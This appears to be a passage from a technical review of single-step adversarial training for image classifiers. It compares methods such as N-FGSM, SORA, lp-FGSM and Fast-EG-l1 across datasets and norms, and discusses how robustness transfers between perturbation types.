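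Pan and Yao used nearly the same network throughout, while Teymourian and colleagues varied the network and the data and kept each method's settings mostly fixed. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. PreAct is a ResNet-18 with its layers in a different order, Wide is a WideResNet-28-10, and SENet is a ResNet-18 that also learns to weight its channels.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PreAct | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Wide | CIFAR-10, SENet | PathMNIST, PreAct |
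|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.5% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| ZeroGrad | 43.1% | 42.6% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiGrad | 43.3% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 24.9% |
| ATAS | 37.3% | 38.1% | 39.5% | 37.3% | 0.9% |
| NuAT | 45.9% | 18.6% | 7.1% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 42.5% | 43.6% | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| ELLE | 40.6% | 40.3% | 16.9% | 40.9% | 34.6% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 43.9% | 1.9% |
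| SORA | 43.8% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.3% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.2% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 50.7% |

N-FGSM, SORA, GradAlign, MultiGrad and ATAS all avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 with every network. GradAlign was less reliable on CIFAR-100 with the wide network, where its average of 7.7% is consistent with one run that avoided the collapse and two that didn't. NuAT, the most robust single-step method in the first column, did badly with the other three networks. With the wide network, its average accuracy was 29.4% under ten-step PGD but only 7.1% under AutoAttack, which suggests masked gradients.

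Single-step training is much harder on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10, and success on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to results on PathMNIST. Tuning helps only some methods. GradAlign's accuracy under ten-step PGD was at most 8.7% at the five penalty strengths the researchers tried. Halving N-FGSM's usual step raised its accuracy to 37.1% but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. ELLE reached 44.2% with a stronger penalty, about the same accuracy as SORA.

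Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method which needs a new search for every dataset isn't really fast, since the search can use more computation than multi-step training. The criticism is fair, but they used PathMNIST to help set SORA's own constants, so SORA's PathMNIST result is not a test on unfamiliar data. Their claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting is too strong. On Tiny-ImageNet with the wide network, SORA had 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM had 16.6%, although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher.

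With a different type of network, a remedy is sometimes unnecessary. Teymourian and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, the transformer did not collapse under plain FGSM training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same as with two-step PGD training (21.9% against 22.2%). Both figures are only about half the convolutional networks' accuracy with two-step PGD training, and on PathMNIST the transformer collapsed too.

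### The remaining gap to multi-step training

In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best single-step methods now come within about half a point of PGD training's robust accuracy and take 37% to 42% of its training time. N-FGSM is simpler and faster than these methods, but its gap to PGD training is 2.7 points.

The gap in robust accuracy between single-step and PGD training widens with perturbation size in the two studies that measured it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign was 2.5 points behind ten-step PGD training at 8/255 and 4.4 points behind at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM was 3.2 points behind at 8/255 and 4.5 at 16/255. Robust accuracy is also much lower at 16/255, so the relative loss more than doubles, from 5% or 6% of the PGD network's robust accuracy to 13% or 14%. Both studies predate the methods that come closest to PGD at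 8/255, and Pan and Yao did not test those methods at larger sizes.

Harder data can widen the gap between single-step and multi-step training at the same perturbation size. On PathMNIST, SORA was 15 points behind ten-step PGD and 5 points behind two-step PGD. Two-step PGD takes only about 50% more computation than a single step. On CIFAR-10, however, N-FGSM was slightly more robust than two-step PGD, though its clean accuracy was almost five points lower.

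## Does the norm used in training decide whether it collapses?

Most of the collapses described so far happened in training against L∞ attacks. Mehouachi and Jabari suspected from this that the norm itself is responsible. They trained one wide network on CIFAR-10 with single steps of 8/255 in L∞ and another with single steps of 32/255 in L2, then tested each with 50-step PGD using the same norm and perturbation size as in training. The L∞ network collapsed and the L2 network stayed stable. The gradient norm rose at the start of the collapse but did not rise this way in the L2 run.

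*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* had already reported a similar contrast in single-step training. L2 training on CIFAR-10 led to robust overfitting, a slow decline in robust test accuracy. L∞ training with a random start and steps of 10/255 eventually collapsed on a long schedule, so the researchers had to shorten the steps to 7/255.

Mehouachi and Jabari then tried norms between L2 and L∞. Their method, lp-FGSM, takes the single step that maximises the linear approximation of the loss for a chosen p. With ε fixed at 8/255 and 30 epochs of training, networks trained with p of 32 or more were at first the most robust to L∞ attacks, then collapsed. Low values of p prevented the collapse but made networks less robust. With p = 2 and p = 4, accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20% to 40%. The highest p that avoided collapse was about 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and higher on SVHN,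 while CIFAR-100 networks collapsed from p = 16 upwards.

### Norm and length change together

These experiments vary both the norm and the length of the perturbation. The L2 step of 32/255 is about 14 times shorter in L2 norm than the FGSM step of 8/255. An FGSM step that short would change each pixel value by 0.6/255. Plain FGSM training is stable at ten times that size, so the first comparison isn't evidence that L2 training is safer.

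The runs with fixed ε have the same problem, because the maximum Euclidean length of a step increases with p. The table gives the size of an FGSM step of that length on CIFAR-10.

| p | Greatest L2 length at ε = 8/255 | Equally long FGSM step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.1/255 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 1.1/255 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.9/255 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 4.8/255 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 6.2/255 |
| 64 | 1.53 | 7.1/255 |
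| ∞ | 1.74 | 8/255 |

Step length alone predicts the CIFAR results quite well. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments with the same type of wide network, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 was unreliable at 6/255, almost exactly the step length for p = 32. On CIFAR-100 the limit was between 4/255 and 6/255, and the step for p = 16 falls in that range. The low robustness at p = 2 and p = 4 is also expected, because those models were trained on perturbations of about one pixel level or less and tested at eight.

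Perturbation length explains the SVHN results less well. De Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM training fail on SVHN at 4/255. If only length mattered, the limit on p would therefore be lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, but Mehouachi and Jabari found a higher one. This is weak evidence for an effect of the norm, because studies disagree about the perturbation size at which SVHN training collapses.

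### L2 training at larger sizes

A fair test would scale ε so that the step has the same Euclidean length for every p. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues come closest to this in an appendix, where they trained on CIFAR-10 with single L2 steps much larger than usual. Training collapsed at a step size of around 2, the same Euclidean length as an FGSM step of 9.2/255.

L2 training can therefore collapse too. It does seem to stay stable at slightly longer steps, since plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 is stable at 6/255 (a length of 1.30) but collapses at 8/255 (1.74). To first order, the L2 step also raises the loss more than any other step of the same length, so it is the stronger attack. The norm probably has some effect, but far less than the comparison of 8/255 with 32/255 suggests. The figure of "around 2" is also rough and comes from one dataset.

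L2 training on the original images did not collapse at a perturbation size of ε = 1.5. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues made it collapse at that size by adding their label-revealing patterns to the images at a strength close to ε. At ε = 1, the same range of pattern strengths did not cause a collapse. In L2, as in L∞, whether training collapses depends on both the perturbation size and the features in the data.

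Researchers rarely train at these sizes, so they have had few chances to see an L2 collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives 0.5 as the usual L2 perturbation size on CIFAR-10, which is the same L2 length as an FGSM step of 2.3/255. The abstract of Mehouachi and Jabari's *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* qualifies the original claim, stating that collapse occurs mainly under L∞ "with small perturbations".

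Mehouachi and Jabari's own theory also implies that size matters in L2. If the loss is convex in the ball, its maximum is on the boundary, at a perturbation that satisfies

δ = ε·∇L(x + δ)/‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂

The single L2 step is what this equation gives when δ on the right-hand side is zero. Putting the result back in and repeating leads to the true maximum if

K = 2ε·‖H‖/‖g‖₂ < 1

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature of the loss in the ball. K grows in proportion to ε. For any fixed amount of curvature there is a size beyond which the theory no longer guarantees that the first step points roughly the right way.

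Perturbation length can't fully explain collapse, even within L∞, because N-FGSM avoids collapse with long perturbations. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found that FGSM-RS worked up to ε = 11/255 without clipping, compared with 8/255 with it. If the step stays equal to ε, the typical change per pixel value at 11/255 is 12.7/255, well beyond the length at which plain FGSM training collapses. The direction or variety of the perturbations must also matter.

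### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari look for that something in the shape of the gradient. They measure it with the participation ratio, which physicists use to estimate how many sites an electron is spread over. Their version is

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

The ratio is 1 if only one coordinate has a nonzero slope and d if all d slopes are equally steep. For the gradient g = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1), ‖g‖₁ is 4.6 and ‖g‖₂² is 10.26, so PR₁ is 4.6²/10.26, or about 2.06 out of a possible 4, which means the gradient is concentrated in roughly two of the four coordinates.

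PR₁ also determines the angle θ between the FGSM step and the L2 step, which points along the gradient:

cos θ = √(PR₁/d)

In the example, the L∞ step is 44 degrees from the gradient (a cosine of 0.72), and the L4 step is 25 degrees from it. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that the angle between the Lp step and the gradient increases with p, from zero at p = 2 to θ at p = ∞.

They hypothesize that training collapses when the gradient is highly concentrated in a few coordinates and the perturbation has an L∞ bound. Most of the FGSM step's length then lies in coordinates where the loss has little slope, and the step points further and further away from the gradient. Multi-step attacks can exploit the weaknesses that such steps miss. The reasoning is similar to that behind ZeroGrad, which leaves coordinates with small slopes unchanged. lp-FGSM moves these coordinates less than the others.

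In a CIFAR-10 run, PR₁ dropped sharply as the collapse began. The timing supports the hypothesis but doesn't show which came first, because a collapse bends the loss surface, which could concentrate the gradient. In their supplement, Mehouachi and Jabari describe a more complicated pattern of a moderate rise, then a drop and a partial recovery, which they say needs more investigation.

The hypothesis could also explain why noise helps. Suppose each coordinate of the example gradient receives uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise is often larger than the smallest slope but hardly affects the largest, and PR₁ rises from 2.06 to about 2.14 (using the average norms). Mehouachi and Jabari prove a general version of this, provided the noise is larger than enough of the small coordinates. Noise smaller than every slope slightly lowers PR₁ on average. Their proof covers noise added to the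 gradient, whereas FGSM-RS and N-FGSM add noise to the image. Mehouachi and Jabari acknowledge that the network may turn image noise into something quite different.

### Choosing p for each image

lp-FGSM can choose a separate p for every image, so that the step stays closer to the gradient. To do this cheaply it needs a second quantity, the entropy gap. Let ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ be coordinate i's share of the total slope. The gap is

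ΔH = (average of −log ρᵢ) − (sum of −ρᵢ·log ρᵢ)

The sum on the right is the ordinary Shannon entropy. The gap is zero when all slopes are equally steep, and coordinates with almost no slope make it large. For the example gradient, the gap is 2.00 − 0.93 = 1.07.

With q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, the cosine between the L2 and Lp steps is approximately cos θ·(1 + (q − 1)·ΔH) when q is close to 1. The method sets a target for this angle and solves for q:

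q = 1 + [ cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1 ]/ΔH

The parameter β is the fraction by which the angle should shrink. With β = 0.1, the target angle in the example is 39.7 degrees. The rule gives p ≈ 16, which produces an angle of 39.9 degrees. With β = 0.01, it gives p ≈ 144. The approximation is worse for large β. At β = 1 the angle should be zero, which requires p = 2, but the rule gives 3.7.

Mehouachi and Jabari found that PR₁ and the entropy gap both fell at the onset of a collapse. Both changes raise q and so lower p. It is slightly odd for them to fall together, since a perfectly even gradient has an entropy gap of zero but a high PR₁. Both can fall if the steepest coordinates take a larger share of the slope while fewer coordinates are close to zero.

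Lowering p at a fixed ε also shortens the step, so the remedy, like the original observation, does not separate the effect of the step's shape from that of its length. How much the step shortens depends on β. If the slopes on a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution, the rule would give about the same two values of p as in the small example. At ε = 8/255, the step would then be about as long as an FGSM step of 5/255 with β = 0.1, and only about 6% shorter than a full FGSM step with β = 0.01.

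Mehouachi and Jabari used β = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and report no collapse even at 16/255. If the gradients were close to normal, a 6% reduction in length couldn't explain that, so the cause would have to be the adjustment for individual images or the slightly different direction. It is also surprising that values of p above 100 should be safe, because their fixed-p runs collapsed at p = 32 and above. The two sets of runs used different optimisers, and the method comparison used dropout, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting p.

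### How well adaptive lp-FGSM works

The table shows Mehouachi and Jabari's results for the wide network on CIFAR-10, averaged over several seeds.

| Size | lp-FGSM, PGD-50-10 | N-FGSM, PGD-50-10 | lp-FGSM, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.3% | 49.5% | 42.4% | 41.7% |
| 12/255 | 41.1% | 36.8% | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| 16/255 | 37.2% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 22.5% |

At 16/255, lp-FGSM leads by 12 points under PGD-50-10 but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. The smaller lead under the stronger attack could be a sign of partly masked gradients, but the two sets of figures probably come from different networks. FGSM-RS at 8/255 scores 0.0% under PGD-50-10 and 35.8% under AutoAttack, which would be almost impossible for the same networks because AutoAttack is normally the stronger test.

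On ImageNet, Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs with β = 0.1. At a perturbation size of 6/255, the resulting model had 19.79% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM. It was also more accurate at 4/255 (28.35% against 26.28%) but slightly less accurate at 2/255 (37.94% against 38.07%).

The lp-FGSM paper took the other methods' figures from de Jorge and colleagues instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in training may account for a gap of under three points. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM network did not collapse and was slightly more robust than lp-FGSM (20.6%), though it was trained with a different recipe.

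The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Mehouachi and Jabari used Pan and Yao's benchmark code and changed only the attack step of plain FGSM training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method, lp-FGSM, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.3% to 46.8%, with no collapse in three runs and only 2% more training time. N-FGSM did slightly better, at 47.8%. On CIFAR-100, lp-FGSM reached 24.3% but collapsed late in training, after the checkpoint that the benchmark selects. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β in that case. They had seen no collapse in earlier 200-epoch runs on the same two datasets with a wide network and a different optimiser, so the method's stability depends on the training setup.

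Adding a random start and a penalty on changes in the class scores, both used in the strongest single-step methods, raised lp-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on CIFAR-100. These results are within half a point of the best single-step method on each dataset. Training took about 1.4 times as long as with plain FGSM.

A control experiment used the same recipe on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary FGSM step. One of three runs collapsed at epoch 37. The other two averaged 49.3% robust accuracy, nearly the same as with the lp step, but their clean accuracy was about three points lower. The lp step may therefore make training more reliable without making a network that doesn't collapse much more robust. The evidence is too limited to be sure, since one of three runs collapsed with FGSM and none of three with the lp step.

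### L1 training and sparse perturbations

L1 training seems to be the least stable, so a lower norm does not always make training safer. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that L1 training is more likely to collapse than L2 or L∞ training. Some multi-step L1 methods also fail suddenly.

The geometry makes this less surprising. Mehouachi and Jabari's result about angles covers only p of 2 and above. As p falls below 2, the step turns away from the gradient again. The exact L1 step changes only the steepest coordinate, and for a gradient with 3,072 normally distributed components, that step is about 86 degrees from the gradient.

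Each step of an L1 attack usually moves the K coordinates with the steepest slopes by α/K each, in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result back into the L1 ball. Jiang and colleagues found that such steps are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations, which change few pixel values. The network can learn to resist these but remain vulnerable to attacks that spread the same budget over many values.

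Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein showed in *Mind the Box* (2021) that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness because its attacks were too weak. They designed attacks that treat the L1 ball and the valid pixel range as a single constraint, and used these to build an L1 version of AutoAttack. According to Zhong and colleagues, this version finds non-sparse perturbations that an earlier attack based on the steepest coordinates misses.

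Fast-EG-l1, Jiang and colleagues' remedy, takes an L2 step and then projects it into an L1 ball:

δ = P( δ₀ + α·g/‖g‖₂ )

Here δ₀ is the starting perturbation and P is the projection, which subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. The recommended settings are α = √ε and a training budget of 2ε.

The step length √ε is the greatest Euclidean length that an L1 perturbation of size ε can have on an image, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. For ε = 12, the benchmark size on CIFAR-10, the step length is 3.46 and the training budget is 24. If the gradient is again normally distributed and the attack starts from the clean image, the projection leaves about a quarter of the 3,072 values changed, which makes the attack much denser than one that changes only a few coordinates.

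The table gives accuracy under the L1 version of AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class version of ImageNet, and AutoPGD is a multi-step training method.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 | Hours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 0.76 |
| GradAlign | 36.4% | 33.2% | – | 1.52 |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 35.8% | 30.3% | 0.65 |
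| NuAT | 48.4% | 36.5% | 45.8% | 1.01 |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 0.67 |
| AutoPGD | 55.8% | 42.2% | – | 2.58 |

Fast-EG-l1 is the most robust of the fast methods on all three datasets. It is 5.5 points behind multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and takes about a quarter of the time. Remedies that work well in L∞ rank differently in L1. GradAlign is no better than FGSM-RS, and N-FGSM is worse than FGSM-RS on ImageNet-100.

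Much of the success of Fast-EG-l1 depends on the larger training budget. When Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of ε instead of 2ε, robust accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.2% and clean accuracy from 76.1% to 69.7%. At 3ε, robust accuracy was 48.1% and clean accuracy was 70.1%. Replacing the coordinate steps with an L2 step alone is evidently not enough. Doubling the budget might also help some of the other methods.

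Comparing norms again means comparing the Euclidean lengths of the perturbations. An attacker with an L1 budget of 12 can change every pixel value by about one level, which gives a length of 0.22. The attacker can also use that budget to change twelve values from 0 to 1, which gives a length of 3.46, twice that of an FGSM step of 8/255. So the sparse perturbations that cause trouble in L1 training can also be the long ones.

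### L0 training and the choice of pixels

An L0 bound limits how many pixels an attacker may change, but each changed pixel can take any valid colour. A pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change. Zhong and colleagues let an attack change up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels. The set of permitted perturbations is also not convex, since the average of two 20-pixel perturbations can change 40 pixels. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double the number of pixels it changes.

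ResNet-18 networks were trained with Sparse-PGD, an iterative attack for this setting, and tested with Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong sparse attacks. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with 20 attack steps and 0.0% after training with one.

Clean accuracy stays high in the usual collapse, but in L0 training it fluctuated wildly throughout, even in the final phase with a low learning rate. Random starts did not prevent the L0 collapse. Accuracy was higher on the perturbed training images than on clean ones, as in label leaking.

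Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the attack's choice of pixels. They shrank the single-step attack's perturbations to between 20% and 80% of full strength and retested the collapsed networks. After training with a limit of 20 pixels, the lowest accuracy was 69.1%, at 20% strength, compared with 77.5% on clean images. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero. Kim and colleagues' checkpoints, which are used to find a shorter perturbation in the same direction, would therefore help little here.

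The locations, by contrast, were mostly wrong. On networks trained with the 20-step attack, the single-step attack and Sparse-AutoAttack rarely had more than about a quarter of their pixels in common. Allowing more pixels during training made the attack more likely to include the right ones but destabilised training further. With a training limit of 120 pixels, clean accuracy was 32.5%, and accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was still zero.

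Most remedies developed for other norms also failed. With settings chosen by a thorough search, GradAlign and two methods that build on N-FGSM had between 0.0% and 0.1% robust accuracy, and free training had 8.9%. Only NuAT did reasonably well, with 51.9%. The best 20-step method in the comparison had 61.7%.

### A rougher loss surface

Zhong and colleagues argue that L0 training is also harder because its loss changes abruptly as the weights change. A tiny change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient used to update the weights then jumps. They prove that the jump is at most

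L_θx·‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L_θ

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations before and after the change, and the two constants measure how strongly the network's outputs depend on its weights and how that dependence varies with the input. The bound grows with the distance between the two perturbations. The table shows the greatest possible Euclidean distance at common training sizes on CIFAR-10.

| Bound | Training size | Greatest distance |
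|---|---|---|
| L0 | 120 pixels (360 values) | 26.8 |
| L1 | 24 | 6.9 |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

This order matches how unstable the studies found training to be, with L0 the worst and L2 the most stable. However, it ranks the norms only at their usual sizes. An L2 size of 2 would give a distance of 4, slightly more than L∞ at 8/255, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw L2 training collapse at around that size.

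L0 is also an extreme case in terms of curvature. The largest curvatures of the loss with respect to the weights were greater in L0 training than in the other three norms, even when the attack could change only one pixel. Only L0 training collapsed in this comparison, but that doesn't show that plain single-step training would have been stable in the other norms. The L1 network was trained with Fast-EG-l1 and the L∞ network with GradAlign, both designed to prevent collapse, and the L2 network was trained with a perturbation size of only 0.5.

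The remedy is to smooth the loss in two ways. One is to replace hard labels with soft ones that give some probability to other classes, for example by averaging in the network's earlier predictions. The other is to add a loss on clean images, as Goodfellow and colleagues originally did. Adding the clean loss alone raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to only 2.6%, while soft labels alone raised it to 29.3%. TRADES, an established loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, combines both kinds of smoothing and gave 31.0%. Adding soft labels from earlier predictions to TRADES raised this to 61.4%, and also adding noise in the style of N-FGSM raised it to 63.0%. Zhong and colleagues call this last combination Fast-LS-l0.

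Fast-LS-l0 took 0.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10. The same combination with 20 attack steps took 5.4 hours and reached 65.5% robust accuracy, 2.5 points higher, with almost the same clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, with a limit of 200 pixels, Fast-LS-l0 reached 72.4% in 44 hours, and the multi-step version reached 77.8% in 360 hours. The additions also raised the robust accuracy of plain 20-step training on CIFAR-10 from 36.2% to 61.0%, so part of the apparent advantage of a stronger attack came from a smoother loss.

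## Does training in one norm protect against attacks in another?

A network that resists every perturbation in one ball also resists every perturbation in any ball inside it, whichever norm defines the inner ball. Training in one norm can therefore guarantee some protection in others. The amount depends on how large a ball in the other norm fits inside the first.

An L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation on one coordinate, so an L2 ball fits inside an L∞ ball of radius ε only if its own radius is at most ε. The corners of the L∞ ball are ε√d from its centre, so it fits inside an L2 ball of radius r only if ε is at most r/√d. The table shows the results of applying these rules, and the matching ones for L1, to the usual perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10.

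| Robust at | Guaranteed L∞ size | Guaranteed L2 size | Guaranteed L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Robustness to L∞ perturbations of the usual size guarantees robustness to L2 perturbations of only about 6% of the usual L2 size, and to L1 perturbations of only about 0.26% of the usual L1 size. L2 and L1 robustness guarantee more, but still only up to 29% and 12% of the usual L∞ size, respectively.

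These guarantees need true robustness. A network that has only survived a weak attack in one norm may have no protection in any other.

Failures also carry over from a smaller ball to a larger one that contains it. In the collapsed network of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, FGSM perturbations of about 1.6/255 did the most damage. On a CIFAR-10 image these have an L2 length of about 0.35, so an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 could use them. A collapse in L∞ training can therefore leave a network vulnerable to ordinary L2 attacks.

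### How far protection can exceed the guarantee

A linear classifier shows what determines the protection beyond the guarantee. Its answer changes when a perturbation cancels the score w·x + b, and the smallest Lp perturbation that does this has size |w·x + b|/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the smallest successful L∞ perturbation has size r, the smallest successful L2 perturbation has size

r·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

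The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is the square root of the participation ratio of the weights, so it lies between 1 and √d. The guarantee covers the case where the ratio is 1 because one coordinate has all the weight. If the weights on CIFAR-10 followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be about 44, and robustness at 8/255 in L∞ would come with robustness at about 1.4 in L2, nearly three times the usual L2 size.

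L∞ training penalises ‖w‖₁. Among weights of equal Euclidean length, ‖w‖₁ is smallest when they are concentrated in one coordinate, so L∞ training favours concentrated weights, which are the most vulnerable to L1 attacks. L1 training penalises the largest weight, so it favours evenly spread weights, which are the most vulnerable to L∞ attacks. L2 training favours neither arrangement. This is only a rough guide for deep networks, because their gradients change from point to point.

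### Single-step training on ImageNet

A comparison by Kurakin and colleagues seems at first to be strong evidence against transfer from L2 to L∞. They trained one ImageNet network on single gradient steps rescaled to an L2 length of ε. Under a sign attack of size 16, it had 22.5% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for a network trained on sign steps towards the least likely class.

Most of this difference comes from the size of the steps. The researchers measured both kinds of step in pixel levels, with ε up to 16. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so an L2 step of length 16 changes each value by about 0.03 levels when spread evenly. A sign step of size 16 changes each value by 16 levels, which makes it 518 times as long. Perfect robustness to the L2 steps would guarantee robustness to L∞ perturbations of only about 0.03 levels, and the smallest sign attack in the comparison,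 at size 2, was 65 times that size.

The two networks were also tested against different attacks, the L2-trained one against least-likely-class steps and the sign-trained one against FGSM. The next table compares the results for least-likely-class steps. Its first and last rows come from a separate experiment with longer training.

| Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
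| Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Gradient with L2 length ε | 44.0% | 33.2% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Gradient with largest change ε | 52.2% | 39.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Sign steps, least likely class | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |

The L2-trained network did better than the ordinary one at sizes 2 and 4 but not at 8 or 16. Kurakin and colleagues write that training on any one of their single-step attacks gave robustness to all the others. For rescaled gradients, the results support this only at small sizes.

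The third row suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. These steps point in the same direction as the L2 steps, but the researchers scaled them so that the largest change to any value was ε. If the gradients were normally distributed, these steps would be about 110 times as long as the L2 steps. Real gradients are probably more concentrated, which would make the factor smaller. Yet accuracy at size 2 was only eight points higher.

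The other part of the explanation is probably that the sign-trained network had learned to resist sign steps in particular, since iterative attacks still defeated it. Graded steps along the gradient don't give a network the same pattern to learn. The sign-trained network had little true robustness, so the experiment is weak evidence about transfer between norms.

### Single-step training on CIFAR-10

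Mehouachi and Jabari tested their single-step CIFAR-10 networks under 50-step L2 attacks as well as L∞ attacks. Accuracy under the L2 attacks hardly changed with the norm p used in training, and they infer that L2 robustness is less sensitive to the choice of norm than L∞ robustness is.

The size of the L2 attack makes this result hard to interpret. They state only one size for the experiment, 8/255. If they used it for the L2 attack too, the attack was a sixteenth of the usual size of 0.5, and any network that truly resists L∞ attacks of 8/255 must also withstand it. Their opening comparison used an L2 size of 32/255, which is still a quarter of the usual size. Even a collapsed network might keep most of its accuracy under attacks this small, so similar accuracy across training norms doesn't show that the training norm is unimportant at 0.5.

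Their results in the other direction are more surprising. A network that is robust to Lp perturbations of size ε is guaranteed to be robust to L∞ perturbations only up to size ε·d^(−1/p), where d is the input dimension. At ε = 8/255, this is 0.14/255 for p = 2 and 1.1/255 for p = 4. Yet networks trained with the L2 and L4 norms kept 20% to 40% accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 8/255.

If this result holds, it is the clearest case of transfer from single-step training. But the robustness is large for such small training perturbations, so the result needs a replication that states the size of every training and test attack.

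### Multi-step training on CIFAR-10

Multi-step experiments give better measurements, but they can't show how networks trained with single-step attacks would behave. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 against either ten-step L∞ attacks of size 4/255 or twenty-step L1 attacks of size 2000/255 (about 7.8). They tested each network on 1,000 images with several attacks, and counted an image as safe in a given norm only if it survived every attack in that norm.

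| Training | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L1, 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |

Training in either norm gave some protection against attacks in the other, but L1 training transferred better. The L1-trained network was 18 points behind the L∞-trained network under L∞ attacks, while the L∞-trained network was 50 points behind the L1-trained network under L1 attacks.

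This order is expected from the geometry of the norms. L∞ robustness at 4/255 guarantees protection only against L1 attacks up to 1/500 the size of the one used, whereas L1 robustness guarantees protection against L∞ attacks up to about a sixth of the size used. The L1 attack can also produce a perturbation with a larger L2 length. Changing eight values by almost their full range gives a length of 2.8, compared with 0.87 for the L∞ attack.

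Training in L1 required a faster attack than changing one value at a time, so the researchers developed SLIDE, which changes many of the values with the steepest slopes at once. When SLIDE always changed the same share of values, the network overfitted to that share and did not become robust in general. The researchers therefore drew a random share between 0.5% and 20% for each attack. A network can evidently overfit to the form of its training attack even when that attack takes many steps, so passing a test in the training norm does not guarantee protection in other norms.

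### Five kinds of perturbation at many sizes

Testing at a single perturbation size can give a misleading picture of how well robustness transfers. In 2017, Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen attacked the L∞-trained model of Mądry and colleagues with L1-based examples. They used one size per attack, as did Tramèr and Boneh. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested five kinds of perturbation at six or seven sizes each, for a total of 32 attacks. They used ResNet-50 networks and a hundred classes of ImageNet at full resolution.

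Three of the five kinds of attack were L∞, L2 and L1. The JPEG attack limited how much any coefficient could change after the frequency transform used in JPEG compression. The elastic attack bent the image slightly by moving pixels along a smooth field. Training used 10 attack steps, or 30 for elastic attacks, and the tests used 50 or 100. For each training image, the researchers drew the perturbation size at random between zero and a maximum.

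They chose the smallest size for each attack so that training at that size would leave accuracy about as high as ordinary training does. They chose the largest so that it would either lower accuracy substantially in adversarial training or change images enough to confuse people. When they deliberately cut the ranges unevenly, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than over the full ranges.

Robustness to elastic attacks transferred worst. Training with larger elastic deformations generally raised accuracy under large elastic attacks but lowered it under all other kinds of attack. Testing at only one size would have missed that improving robustness to one kind of attack can reduce robustness to others.

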